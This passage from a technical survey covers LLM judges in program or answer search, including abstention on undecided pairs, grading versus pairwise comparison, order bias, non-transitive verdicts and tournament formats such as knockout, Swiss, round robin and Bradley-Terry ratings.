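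| Evenly split or all tied | 3,715 | No verdict |

The disagreement rate for the dominance and three-to-one pairs combined was still only 1.0%, because there were so few three-to-one pairs. Reporting only the overall rate would therefore hide the weaker support for verdicts that depend on the declared trade-off.

A set of weights can also keep one criterion from being outvoted. Another version allowed the weight on safety to rise to 55%, leaving 45% for the other three criteria, so the 238 pairs in which safety alone opposed the majority became undecided again. The majority verdict had contradicted the person in about 6% of those pairs, compared with about 3% of the other three-to-one pairs. Each percentage is based on just 14 errors, so the difference is only suggestive.

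### Choosing a response

An evaluator can respond to an undecided pair in several ways.

| Response | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A wrong verdict would do more harm than none | The user may still need one candidate |
| Keep both | The search is still running | The pool grows |
| Measure more | The measurements are coarse or incomplete | More data cannot settle a genuine trade-off |
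| Declare a trade-off | The user can justify one | The added verdicts may be less reliable |
| Ask a person | The choice depends on that person's priorities | It takes time, and another person may disagree |

Most work on abstention by LLM judges addresses a separate problem, in which the judge has low confidence in its verdict. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a threshold for accepting pairwise verdicts that is guaranteed to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, provided new pairs are statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds become unreliable when a judge chooses among several candidates, because disagreement with people no longer consistently falls as confidence rises. Its method splits the decision into stages and can pass hard cases to stronger models.

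A judge can be confident because it consistently applies its own trade-off between the criteria, so a confidence threshold may miss verdicts that the stated criteria don't support. The weight test assumes the criterion scores are correct, so it can't detect errors in them. An evaluator that gets those scores from an LLM therefore needs both checks.

The prompt also affects how often a judge abstains. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models each made 1,000 comparisons. They declined to choose in 71% to 94% of cases under two prompting schemes, and never under a baseline that forced them to choose. A low abstention rate may therefore mean only that the judge had no way to abstain.

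When two answers tie because the scale is coarse, a further measurement can break the tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. On 3,662 pairs where the grades were equal but the answers differed on the reference measure, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly produced a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

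Repeated tests would not help the user choose between A and B, because B is clearly more accurate and A is clearly faster. But a search can create a new candidate. C fails two tests because it mishandles empty files. If an LLM fixed that fault without changing C's other results, the repaired program would dominate A, B and D, and the user would no longer need to decide how much the failures matter.

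When the user needs to decide, undecided pairs are good candidates for human review. In HUMAINE, the two-to-one pairs made up 8.3% of the majority rule's verdicts but 54% of the verdicts that contradicted the person. Statistical models trained on earlier errors found about as many of these errors with the same amount of review. The models did better when Pan and colleagues also counted verdicts on pairs the person had called a tie as errors. These figures count errors sent for review, and reviewers might not correct all of them.

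The reviewer should be the person whose preference matters, or someone who knows that preference. The reviewer's answers can also narrow the admissible weights for later pairs, although in MultiPref, 15% of the extra verdicts gained from up to four such answers per rater were wrong.

### Shipping a candidate without calling it better

A user who needs a program today needs the system to return one even when the criteria leave the candidates undecided. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate choosing an output from claiming that one candidate is better. In their system, an AI agent attempts a task several times and revises its own instructions between attempts, without access to the benchmark's scores. A second agent inspects the results, for example by opening a spreadsheet or reading a sent message, and also revises its checks.

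An LLM judge then compares the attempts and returns one of three verdicts. "Strict" means the evidence supports a material advantage for one candidate, "equivalent" means it supports there being no material difference, and "undetermined" means the comparison remains unresolved. The judge names a preferred candidate only when the verdict is strict. Otherwise, it names a "representative" to submit, and its prompt includes a warning that this choice is not evidence of improvement.

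The system adopts new instructions only if the attempt they produced wins two comparisons, each by a strict verdict in both presentation orders. It can therefore submit an attempt while rejecting the instructions that produced it.

This happened in a task where the agent had to score the health of customer accounts. The new attempt gave one customer 50 points and the incumbent gave 35. The judge called the attempts equivalent because both scores fell in the same category. The system submitted the new attempt but kept the old instructions. The benchmark's hidden checks later passed the new attempt and failed the incumbent, so the system had submitted the right output but probably rejected a useful revision to the instructions.

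In another task, the agent had to merge duplicate support tickets and report only the items it had acted on. The judge first rated two attempts equivalent because it found no material difference between them. In the next round, the inspecting agent read the messages sent in each attempt and found that one broke the instructions by also mentioning issues left untouched. The judge then strictly preferred the other attempt, which passed the hidden checks.

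Lin and colleagues report that their system rejected 89.3% of revisions that made results worse on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, an earlier system that also revises both agent and evaluator, rejected 71.2%. About 77% of the revisions that each system accepted were improvements. The comparison is imperfect because each system judged its own revisions. The published counts also omit the improvements that each system rejected, so it is unknown how many the stricter rule lost.

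The new system also completed more of the tasks, 37.0% against 33.7%. Lin and colleagues tested versions with parts removed, but all of them kept the strict adoption rule, so the results do not show how much that rule contributed. A three-way verdict also does not prevent confident mistakes. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for the date of a report, and the system replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

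A search that keeps one incumbent has good reason to require a strict win before replacing it. If the search uses dominance and also replaces the incumbent whenever a pair is undecided, it could move from A to B and then from B to D, since both pairs are undecided, and end with a program that A dominates. Keeping the incumbent when a pair is undecided avoids this, but the result then depends on the order in which candidates arrive. If B arrives before A, the search keeps B.

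The final choice can rest on weaker evidence than a replacement or a claim of improvement. The majority rule contradicted people on 13% of the two-to-one pairs in HUMAINE, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. It makes little sense to discard that information when a mistake does little harm and the user needs an answer now, but a 13% error rate may be too high when the verdict decides which instructions an agent uses from then on.

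The range of utility differences can also guide a forced choice. With an accuracy weight between 0.2 and 0.7, choosing A over B loses at most 0.225 on the gated scales, while choosing B could lose 0.65. A user who wants to limit the largest possible loss should ship A. The stated criteria don't include that aim, so the evaluator should record it with the verdict and leave the pair marked as undecided.

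## LLM judges that grade and LLM judges that compare

An LLM judge can grade candidates one at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). In practice, the same LLM may give one candidate the higher grade and then pick the other in a direct comparison. Both methods would pick the same winner if the judge assigned each candidate one fixed value and used it for both grading and comparing.

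### How each protocol works

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses typical prompts for both protocols. The pointwise prompt contains a question, some formatting instructions and one answer. It tells the judge to check each instruction in turn and then give a score from 1 to 7. The pairwise prompt contains two answers and asks for "A", "B" or, for a tie, "C". Both prompts tell the judge to ignore length, and the pairwise prompt adds that it should ignore the order of the answers.

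Many prompts ask for a rationale before the verdict. A pairwise template in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) has the judge return an analysis, the deciding criterion, and a verdict of A, B or tie. Naming the deciding criterion can help the user spot a trade-off that the judge has added.

An LLM judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order, even when the judge is told to ignore it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. The result changed in 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge and in 76.2% with Llama3-8B. Evaluators therefore often run each comparison in both orders.

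The results of the two runs still have to be combined into one verdict. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. One method records a tie because the verdicts disagree. Another averages the probabilities to 65% and declares A the winner.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

An LLM assigns a probability to every grade it might write, but its text shows only one grade. The expected grade, described earlier, averages all the possible grades, weighted by probability. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared this average with the single most likely verdict in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and data, and found that the average was more accurate in 92 of them.

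On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, using the judge's average grade instead of its most likely grade raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. Its most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and in 72% of those the average grade was higher for the correct answer. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties added 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 points.

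These figures are for judges that gave no rationale. Asking GPT-4o for a brief rationale before the grade reduced the spread of its grades by more than half, because the grade tends to follow the argument the judge has just written. With averaged scores, judges did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases. A search that needs written feedback could request it in a separate call.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the explanations made most judges contradict themselves more often on easy pairs. The results are compatible because explanations can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

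The better protocol also varied with the judge. GPT-4o scored 90.5% on RewardBench when it compared answers and 88.0% when it graded them. Llama-3.1-8B did better by grading, scoring 79.3%, compared with 76.8% for its best pairwise method. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers.

### Why grades and comparisons conflict

Suppose a judge grades programs A and B from 1 to 5 and gives both a 4, so they tie. When asked to compare them directly, the same judge prefers A because A responds faster.

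A coarse grading scale is one reason a judge's grades can conflict with its comparisons. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, both receive a 4, although their expected grades are 3.6 and 4.4. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such conflicts occur in 10,800 pairs of answers, counting a tie under only one method as a conflict.

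With grades from 1 to 5, the conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. TrustJudge, which asks for a grade out of 100 and takes the expected value, reduced the rates to 14.9% and 22.6%. Coarse grades explain only part of the problem, since about four fifths of the conflicts remained for GPT-4o.

Another cause of inconsistency is that the rival answer can change what the judge looks for. A long answer may seem thorough next to a very short one but rambling next to a well-organised one. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". They tested for it by having judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and a broader measure of contradictions fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria seem to contribute to the inconsistency, but a self-written rubric removes only a small part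 of it.

Requiring an LLM judge to pick a winner can also create a preference where the judge has almost none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average grades of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, and on many questions with nearly equal grades, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

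Grades and comparisons agree least often when the candidates are similar. Feng and colleagues built an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5-Chat's grades and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. Two unrelated methods that always named a winner would agree half the time, so the lower figure is probably due to many tied grades.

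### Attractive features that should not count

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features affect the two protocols differently. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each judge favoured. They then told another LLM to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while leaving its facts and mistakes unchanged. A judge's preference flipped if it then favoured the rewritten answer.

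In a second data set, every answer followed three formatting instructions that a program could check. The judge had to assess only the formatting, so the correct result was always a tie.

| Judge | Flips, grading | Flips, comparing | Correct ties, grading | Correct ties, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
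| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Comparisons flipped about 35% of the time and grades about 9%. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether grades resist irrelevant changes only because they respond weakly to any change. They paired an answer that followed three instructions with one that broke one, two or all three of them. Both grading and comparison usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was also made assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while grading stayed almost as accurate.

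That is good evidence for grading when a judge can check the criterion, such as formatting, within a single answer. It is weaker evidence when two programs both meet the specification but differ in clarity, because a judge may give them the same grade despite the difference.

### What comparing does better

LLM judges detect small differences between answers more easily by comparing them than by grading them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested both methods with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. Grading produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, and comparing produced ties on 3.9%. Grading achieved 21.1% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice, and comparing achieved 61.2%. Both of these figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the answers differed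 slightly and 94.1% when they differed greatly.

Comparing every pair did worse than grading, however, when the judge chose among four answers and the test accounted for the tokens used. This was true both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. A better judge can also reduce the need for comparisons. On a sample of 500 questions with four answers each, GPT-5.2's grades alone captured 69.4% of the possible improvement, compared with 43.6% for GPT-4.1-mini's.

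Comparing also avoids drift in the grading scale. The quality that a grade of 4 represents can vary between questions or change when the provider updates the model. In a comparison, the judge evaluates both candidates under the same conditions. GPT-5's grades in the same study had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from higher grades on questions that had generally received better answers, which doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

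*Who can we trust?* (2026) states that comparisons tend to be more stable than grades and closer to human judgement, citing work from 2023 and 2024. The distractor experiments show that this may not hold when candidates differ in style, since comparisons are sensitive to small differences whether or not they matter.

### Measuring non-transitive verdicts

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often pairwise verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo break transitivity. They had these judges compare 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by comparing each with a fixed opponent. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities.

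Their first measure, the Percentage of Non-Transitive cases, counts the instructions on which the verdicts about three models break transitivity. It does not measure the size of the violation. If X always beats Y and Y always beats Z, the case counts equally whether X beats Z 49% of the time or never.

Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation measures how far a judge's preferences among three candidates depart from the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each candidate a hidden strength and derives the odds of winning from the difference between two strengths. If X beats Y with probability 0.7 and Y beats Z with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case and multiply to 49 to 9, so X should beat Z with probability 0.84. The measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and averages the divergence between the predicted and observed values.

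GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap in ability. Sensitivity to answer order explains much of the difference between the judges. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also violated transitivity on some instructions where none of its verdicts depended on order.

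Allowing ties increased both order effects and non-transitivity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced order effects but increased non-transitivity. A checklist helped slightly.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models, but the rankings still depended on which model served as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of the opponent. A search that scores every candidate by its win rate against one baseline has the same weakness.

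### Ties that do not carry over

Transitivity also applies to ties. If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X should tie with Z. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most transitivity violations in their data broke this rule, while cycles were less common.

At least one violation of either kind appeared in 7.2% of sets of four answers for Llama-3.1-70B and 11.7% for GPT-4o. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss separately across both orders and returns the result with the highest total. This cut the rates to 1.9% and 2.8%, and raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reference verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%.

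The size of the improvement is partly due to the earlier method, which recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. Such a tie may show only that the judge was inconsistent, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to other pairs.

Even a careful judge can produce ties that are not transitive. A judge that detects only differences of at least one point, like the tolerance rule applied earlier to programs J, K and L, would rate J and K as tied on accuracy, and K and L as tied, but L as more accurate than J. Each verdict is accurate to within the judge's ability to detect differences. It would be a mistake to treat "too close to tell" as "equal" and conclude that J is as good as L.

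### Does inconsistency on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that common tests of consistency are misleading because most inconsistencies involve pairs that hardly affect the ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two candidates whose strengths differ by 0.1 have win probabilities of about 52% and 48%, so a changed verdict is almost as likely as a repeated one. If the strengths differ by 3, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%, so a changed verdict is strong evidence of an error.

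In a simulation, all the judges agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

They then tested six real judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 graded student essays. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the school texts. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in human ratings, and "distant" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

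| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on most pairs but ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across the 12 combinations of judge and data set, ranking quality correlated with consistency on distant pairs at 0.90. Its correlation with overall consistency was 0.56, which was not statistically significant, though 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

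The triples contained no pure cycles, and almost every violation was an intransitive tie. The judges might still cycle if forced to choose, because the analysis treated any verdict that changed with the presentation order as a tie.

The argument is convincing for ranking a varied collection, but a search often has to rank similar candidates. Once it has found a good program, most new candidates are small changes to it, so nearly all comparisons are close. Feng and colleagues' hard set resembles this situation, and judges were about three times as inconsistent on it as on the easy set. A single wrong choice between close candidates does little harm, but a search makes many such choices in a row. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and candidates become harder to tell apart.

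### Consistency within a run and between runs

An LLM judge can be transitive and still be useless. For example, a judge that made up a random ranking for each run and answered every comparison from it would never produce a cycle within a run, but its rankings would differ from run to run. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure consistency within a run separately from stability between runs in *Can LLMs Rank?*.

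Within a run, they use Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest possible number. At most about a quarter of the triples in a long list can be cyclic, so if a fraction r of all triples is cyclic, the coefficient is close to 1 − 4r. To compare rankings between runs, they use Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

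They applied both measures to rankings of several hundred households by need for housing and of 500 emergency patients by urgency. Of three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, Llama 3 had the fewest cycles on all four data sets. Qwen2.5 had the most cycles on three of them but the most stable rankings on all four. A user who wanted repeatable rankings would therefore have picked the wrong judge by counting cycles. Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right.

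Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. In a Bradley-Terry model with n equally spaced candidates, that share should fall in proportion to 1/n², because the candidates in most triples from a long list are far apart. LLM judges therefore seem to make many errors on distant pairs as well, contrary to Brocai and Becker's account.

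However, the shorter lists were random samples from the longest one. A random triple from a random sample is also a random triple from the longest list, so the expected share of cycles would be the same at every length for any judge. To decide the question, the study would have to report how far apart the members of the cyclic triples were.

### Is a cycle an error or a trade-off?

Cycles can arise even without a faulty judge. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for them in benchmark results for language models, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. One model beat another if it was ahead on at least two of three measures, and no LLM judged the comparisons. Cycles were widespread when accuracy and efficiency measures were combined. A subject counted as cyclic if any set of three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result shows that such cycles are easy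 to find, but not how often a given rule would encounter one.

A cycle in an LLM's choices must involve an error when the questions have correct answers. Two of the four tasks that Chawla and colleagues gave to LLMs had correct answers: which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two concerned jokes and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

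Their finding, mentioned earlier, that noise around a single ranking cannot explain such inconsistencies rests on a rule. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The judges broke this rule too often in nearly all combinations of model and task, including the factual ones, and the result held within a single prompt wording and order.

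The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted for Qwen 2.5 14B contained about three rankings of cities by population. Cities have only one true order by population, so a mixture of rankings does not prove that a judge is weighing legitimate values. The judge may be switching between rough guesses based on, for example, a city's fame or the size of its surrounding region.

Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion would help to distinguish cycles that reflect a real trade-off from cycles that are errors. If a cycle reflects a real trade-off, the judge should rank the candidates transitively on each criterion, and the cycle should appear only when the criteria are combined. Fixing the criteria's weights in advance should then remove it. A cycle within a single criterion, such as the number of tests passed, is an error. A cycle that disappears when the comparisons are repeated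 or the order of the answers is swapped was probably noise.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports an experiment close to this test. On 100 prompts, a judge that assessed each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than one that gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, but cycles remained common in large groups of answers. This suggests that some of the cycles under the single verdict came from the way the judge combined the items. The remaining cycles could come from adding up conflicting items or from inconsistent verdicts on individual items. Telling these causes apart would require the item-level verdicts.

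A real trade-off is a reason to ask the user about priorities, while an error is a reason to measure again or change the judge.

### How far the results apply to current judges

Most of these experiments used judges from 2023 to 2025, and the exact rates will not carry over to current ones. Tripathi and colleagues tested only open models from 2024, and left out GPT models partly because of their strong order effects. Their 35% and 9% figures are therefore a poor estimate of how a current judge will perform, but they are a reason to test it with rewritten answers.

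Newer models still show order effects. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, gave the same verdict in both orders on 80% of the school texts and 73% of the essays. When its two verdicts differed, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts and the second in 97% on the essays. A fixed correction for order would therefore fail, and evaluators still need to run both orders. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, though, and the largest models of 2026 may do better.

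Stronger judges seem to be more consistent. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, swapping the order of the answers changed 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts and 25% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. The figure for people was 33%, but it includes disagreements between them because different people judged the two orders. In Chawla and colleagues' tests, about one ranking was enough to explain Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of cities, while three were needed for the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 14B.

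Feng and colleagues' figures also suggest that order effects account for most of what remains. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict on an average of 3.75 of them. Each of those pairs needs at least one correction before the verdicts can form a ranking, and the average number of corrections needed per question was 4.08. Cycles and broken ties therefore required only about 0.33 more. Some cycles may be hidden, because a pair with two different verdicts can be settled in whichever way fits the ranking.

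The problems caused by the protocol are more likely to last. Recent examples are GPT-5's coarse grades and GPT-6.1-sol's unsupported verdicts, both described in the previous section. A user can test a judge before relying on it. Feng and colleagues' full test involves 19,500 judgements and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model, and the same procedure works on candidates from the user's own search.

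## Choosing a winner from pairwise verdicts

When a search has more than two candidates, it needs a procedure to turn pairwise verdicts into a choice, and different procedures can pick different winners from the same verdicts.

The simplest procedure compares each new candidate with the incumbent and keeps the winner. A knockout puts the candidates into pairs, drops the losers and repeats until one candidate is left. Double elimination drops a candidate only after its second loss. A Swiss tournament keeps every candidate for a fixed number of rounds, pairs candidates with similar records in each round, and selects the one with the best record at the end.

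In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of candidates. Copeland's rule ranks the candidates by wins and losses, while a Borda score is a candidate's average win rate over its opponents. With one verdict per pair and no ties, the two methods give the same ranking. They can differ when the judge repeats its comparisons or reports probabilities. *Joint Consistency* (2026) groups Copeland's rule with Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings, which also reduce the verdicts to one score per candidate. A search that doesn't require a single winner can return the whole non-dominated set.

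| Procedure | Comparisons for n candidates | n = 8 | n = 100 | Can the order of matches change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent against challenger | n − 1 | 7 | 99 | Yes |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 99 | Yes |
| Double elimination | 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 | 14 or 15 | 198 or 199 | Yes |
| Swiss | n/2 × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up | 12 | 350 | Yes |
| Round robin with Copeland or Borda scores | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 4,950 | No |
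| Elo | Any number | | | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry | Any number that links all the candidates | 7 or more | 99 or more | No |
| Non-dominated set | n(n − 1)/2 on each criterion | 28 each | 4,950 each | No |

One comparison can take many calls to a judge. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout to choose among eight answers. In each match, five LLM judges each compare the two answers on a different aspect, such as logical soundness, and do so in both orders. A match takes 10 calls and the knockout takes 70, while a round robin would take 280. Judging the eight answers separately on the same five aspects takes 40 calls, with only one answer in each prompt.

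### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose eight candidates have a true ranking, and the judge is right 90% of the time on every pair, with independent errors. In a knockout, the best candidate has to win three matches, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If the current winner instead faces each new candidate in turn, the best candidate wins 90% of the time when it comes last and has only one match to win, but 48% of the time when it comes first and has to win seven. The average over all positions is 65%.

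A single wrong verdict against the best candidate eliminates it from a knockout, but a round robin limits the damage. Suppose there are eight candidates and every other verdict is right. If the best candidate loses to the fourth-best or a lower candidate, it ties with the second-best on six wins, and a rule that breaks ties by the direct match still picks it. If it loses to the third-best, the top three tie. Another candidate wins outright only if the best loses to the second-best.

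If each knockout match is judged three times, the majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. This raises the best candidate's chance of winning the knockout to 92% and takes 21 comparisons, fewer than a round robin needs. It works only if the errors are independent, and a judge that prefers long answers will usually make the same mistake all three times.

Guan and Du's results suggest repeated errors are a serious problem. They had GPT-5.2 answer 150 competition mathematics problems and GPT-5-mini judge the answers. When one general question, "which solution is better?", decided each match, the knockout picked a correct answer for 66.7% of the problems. Asking the same question five times and taking the majority raised this only to 69.3%. Using five judges that each assessed a different aspect of the solutions raised it to 82.7%.

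Knockouts are less suitable for producing a shortlist. *From What to Why* (2025) uses one to cut 5,000 candidate conditions for a chemical reaction to 50, with a panel of LLM agents voting on each randomly drawn pair. It uses a knockout rather than scores because scores are hard to calibrate across very different conditions. The knockout takes 4,950 matches, while comparing every pair would take about 12.5 million. But if each survivor comes from a random group of 100, strong candidates will often land in the same group, so on average only about 32 of the true best 50 will survive, even if every verdict is right.

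### Tournament formats in experiments

Guan and Du also compared formats on 300 chess problems in which the model had to complete a legal move. With GPT-5.2's answers, the knockout was right on 70.0%, the Swiss tournament on 70.3% and double elimination on 72.3%. Choosing the most common answer gave 52.7%, and choosing the answer that the most judges approved when reading it alone gave 62.0%. When the task was to find the best move, double elimination did slightly worse than the knockout with GPT-5.2 and slightly better with Gemini-3.1-Pro, so across both tasks the extra matches added little accuracy.

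One reason is that the eight answers often include several correct ones, so a correct answer can still win after a wrong verdict against one of them. A majority of the judges also favoured the correct answer in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one.

The random draw of the brackets still affected scores on one set of problems. Guan and Du redrew the brackets five times, and GPT-5.2's score on the Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%. Approval voting scored 36.6%, the same as the worst draw. In the other nine combinations of model and task, even the worst draw beat approval voting.

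Random pairing seems to do more harm when the search needs a full ranking. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan trips. They ranked its attempts eight at a time and rewarded the higher-ranked ones. They compared five ranking formats by measuring how often LLM judges preferred the trained model's plans to a fixed set of reference plans.

| Format | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate after training |
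|---|---|---|
| Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random pairing | 14 | 30.2% |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout first compares every attempt with a reference attempt from the same model, then uses the results to keep the strongest attempts apart in the early rounds. It scored 0.4 points below the round robin overall, with half as many comparisons. That gap is probably noise, because the knockout did better on two of the five kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues attribute double elimination's weaker result to random pairing, but they did not report a knockout without seeding, so the experiment does not separate the effect of seeding from that of the format.

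A Swiss tournament may be good enough for ranking in other settings. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin at about half the cost.

### Cycles and the order of comparison

The winner can depend on the order of the matches even if the judge never changes its verdicts. For example, in the earlier section on fixed rules, record R beats S, S beats T and T beats R.

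| Order of arrival | First match | Second match | Final incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, S, T | R beats S | T beats R | T |
| S, T, R | S beats T | R beats S | R |
| T, R, S | T beats R | S beats T | S |

The candidate that enters last wins, as with programs J, K and L earlier. Swapping the first two doesn't change the result, because the same one wins their match and then loses to the last. In a three-candidate knockout, the candidate that sits out the first round wins for the same reason.

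This path dependence is limited when every member of a group beats every candidate outside it. Only another member can then eliminate a member, so the winner always comes from the group. A candidate that beats all the others is a group of one, so it wins in any order.

Copeland and Borda scores from a full round robin do not depend on the order of the comparisons, because they use all the verdicts at once. However, they need many more comparisons and may not produce a single winner. R, S and T have one win each, so all three tie. The scores also depend on which other candidates are present. If the search removes S, T wins because it beats R.

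Borda scores can rank a candidate that beats every other candidate below one that doesn't. Suppose X beats each of Y and Z in 55% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 95%. X's Borda score is 0.55, but Y's is (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70, so Borda picks Y while Copeland's rule picks X. Copeland's rule suits a user who wants the candidate most likely to win each direct comparison, while Borda rewards large margins over weak opponents.

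### Elo and Bradley-Terry as a return to a scalar

Ratings turn comparisons back into a scalar utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, introduced in the previous section, the probability that x beats y depends on their scores s:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Software chooses the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. A search can then use these scores like any other utility. The scores also predict the verdicts for pairs that nobody compared.

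Like any scalar utility, the scores cannot represent a cycle. Suppose the judge compares each pair of R, S and T ten times and the cycle holds every time. The differences s(R) − s(S), s(S) − s(T) and s(T) − s(R) must add up to zero, so raising one predicted win rate lowers at least one of the others. Because the formula has diminishing returns, a larger difference improves the fit on one pair by less than it worsens the fit on the others. The best fit therefore makes all three scores equal and predicts that every pair will split five to five, although every pair split ten to zero.

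Three equally good candidates would also get equal scores, so the ratings alone don't reveal the cycle. Comparing their predictions with the actual results does, because if the candidates really were equal, the chance of these win counts would be about one in a billion.

A Bradley-Terry fit has the same weakness as Borda scores when the verdicts do not follow the model. If every pair is compared the same number of times, it ranks candidates by total wins, so it would also place Y above X in the example with the 95% win rate. If a candidate wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit. Software usually adds a penalty to keep such scores finite, and the size of the candidate's lead then depends on that penalty.

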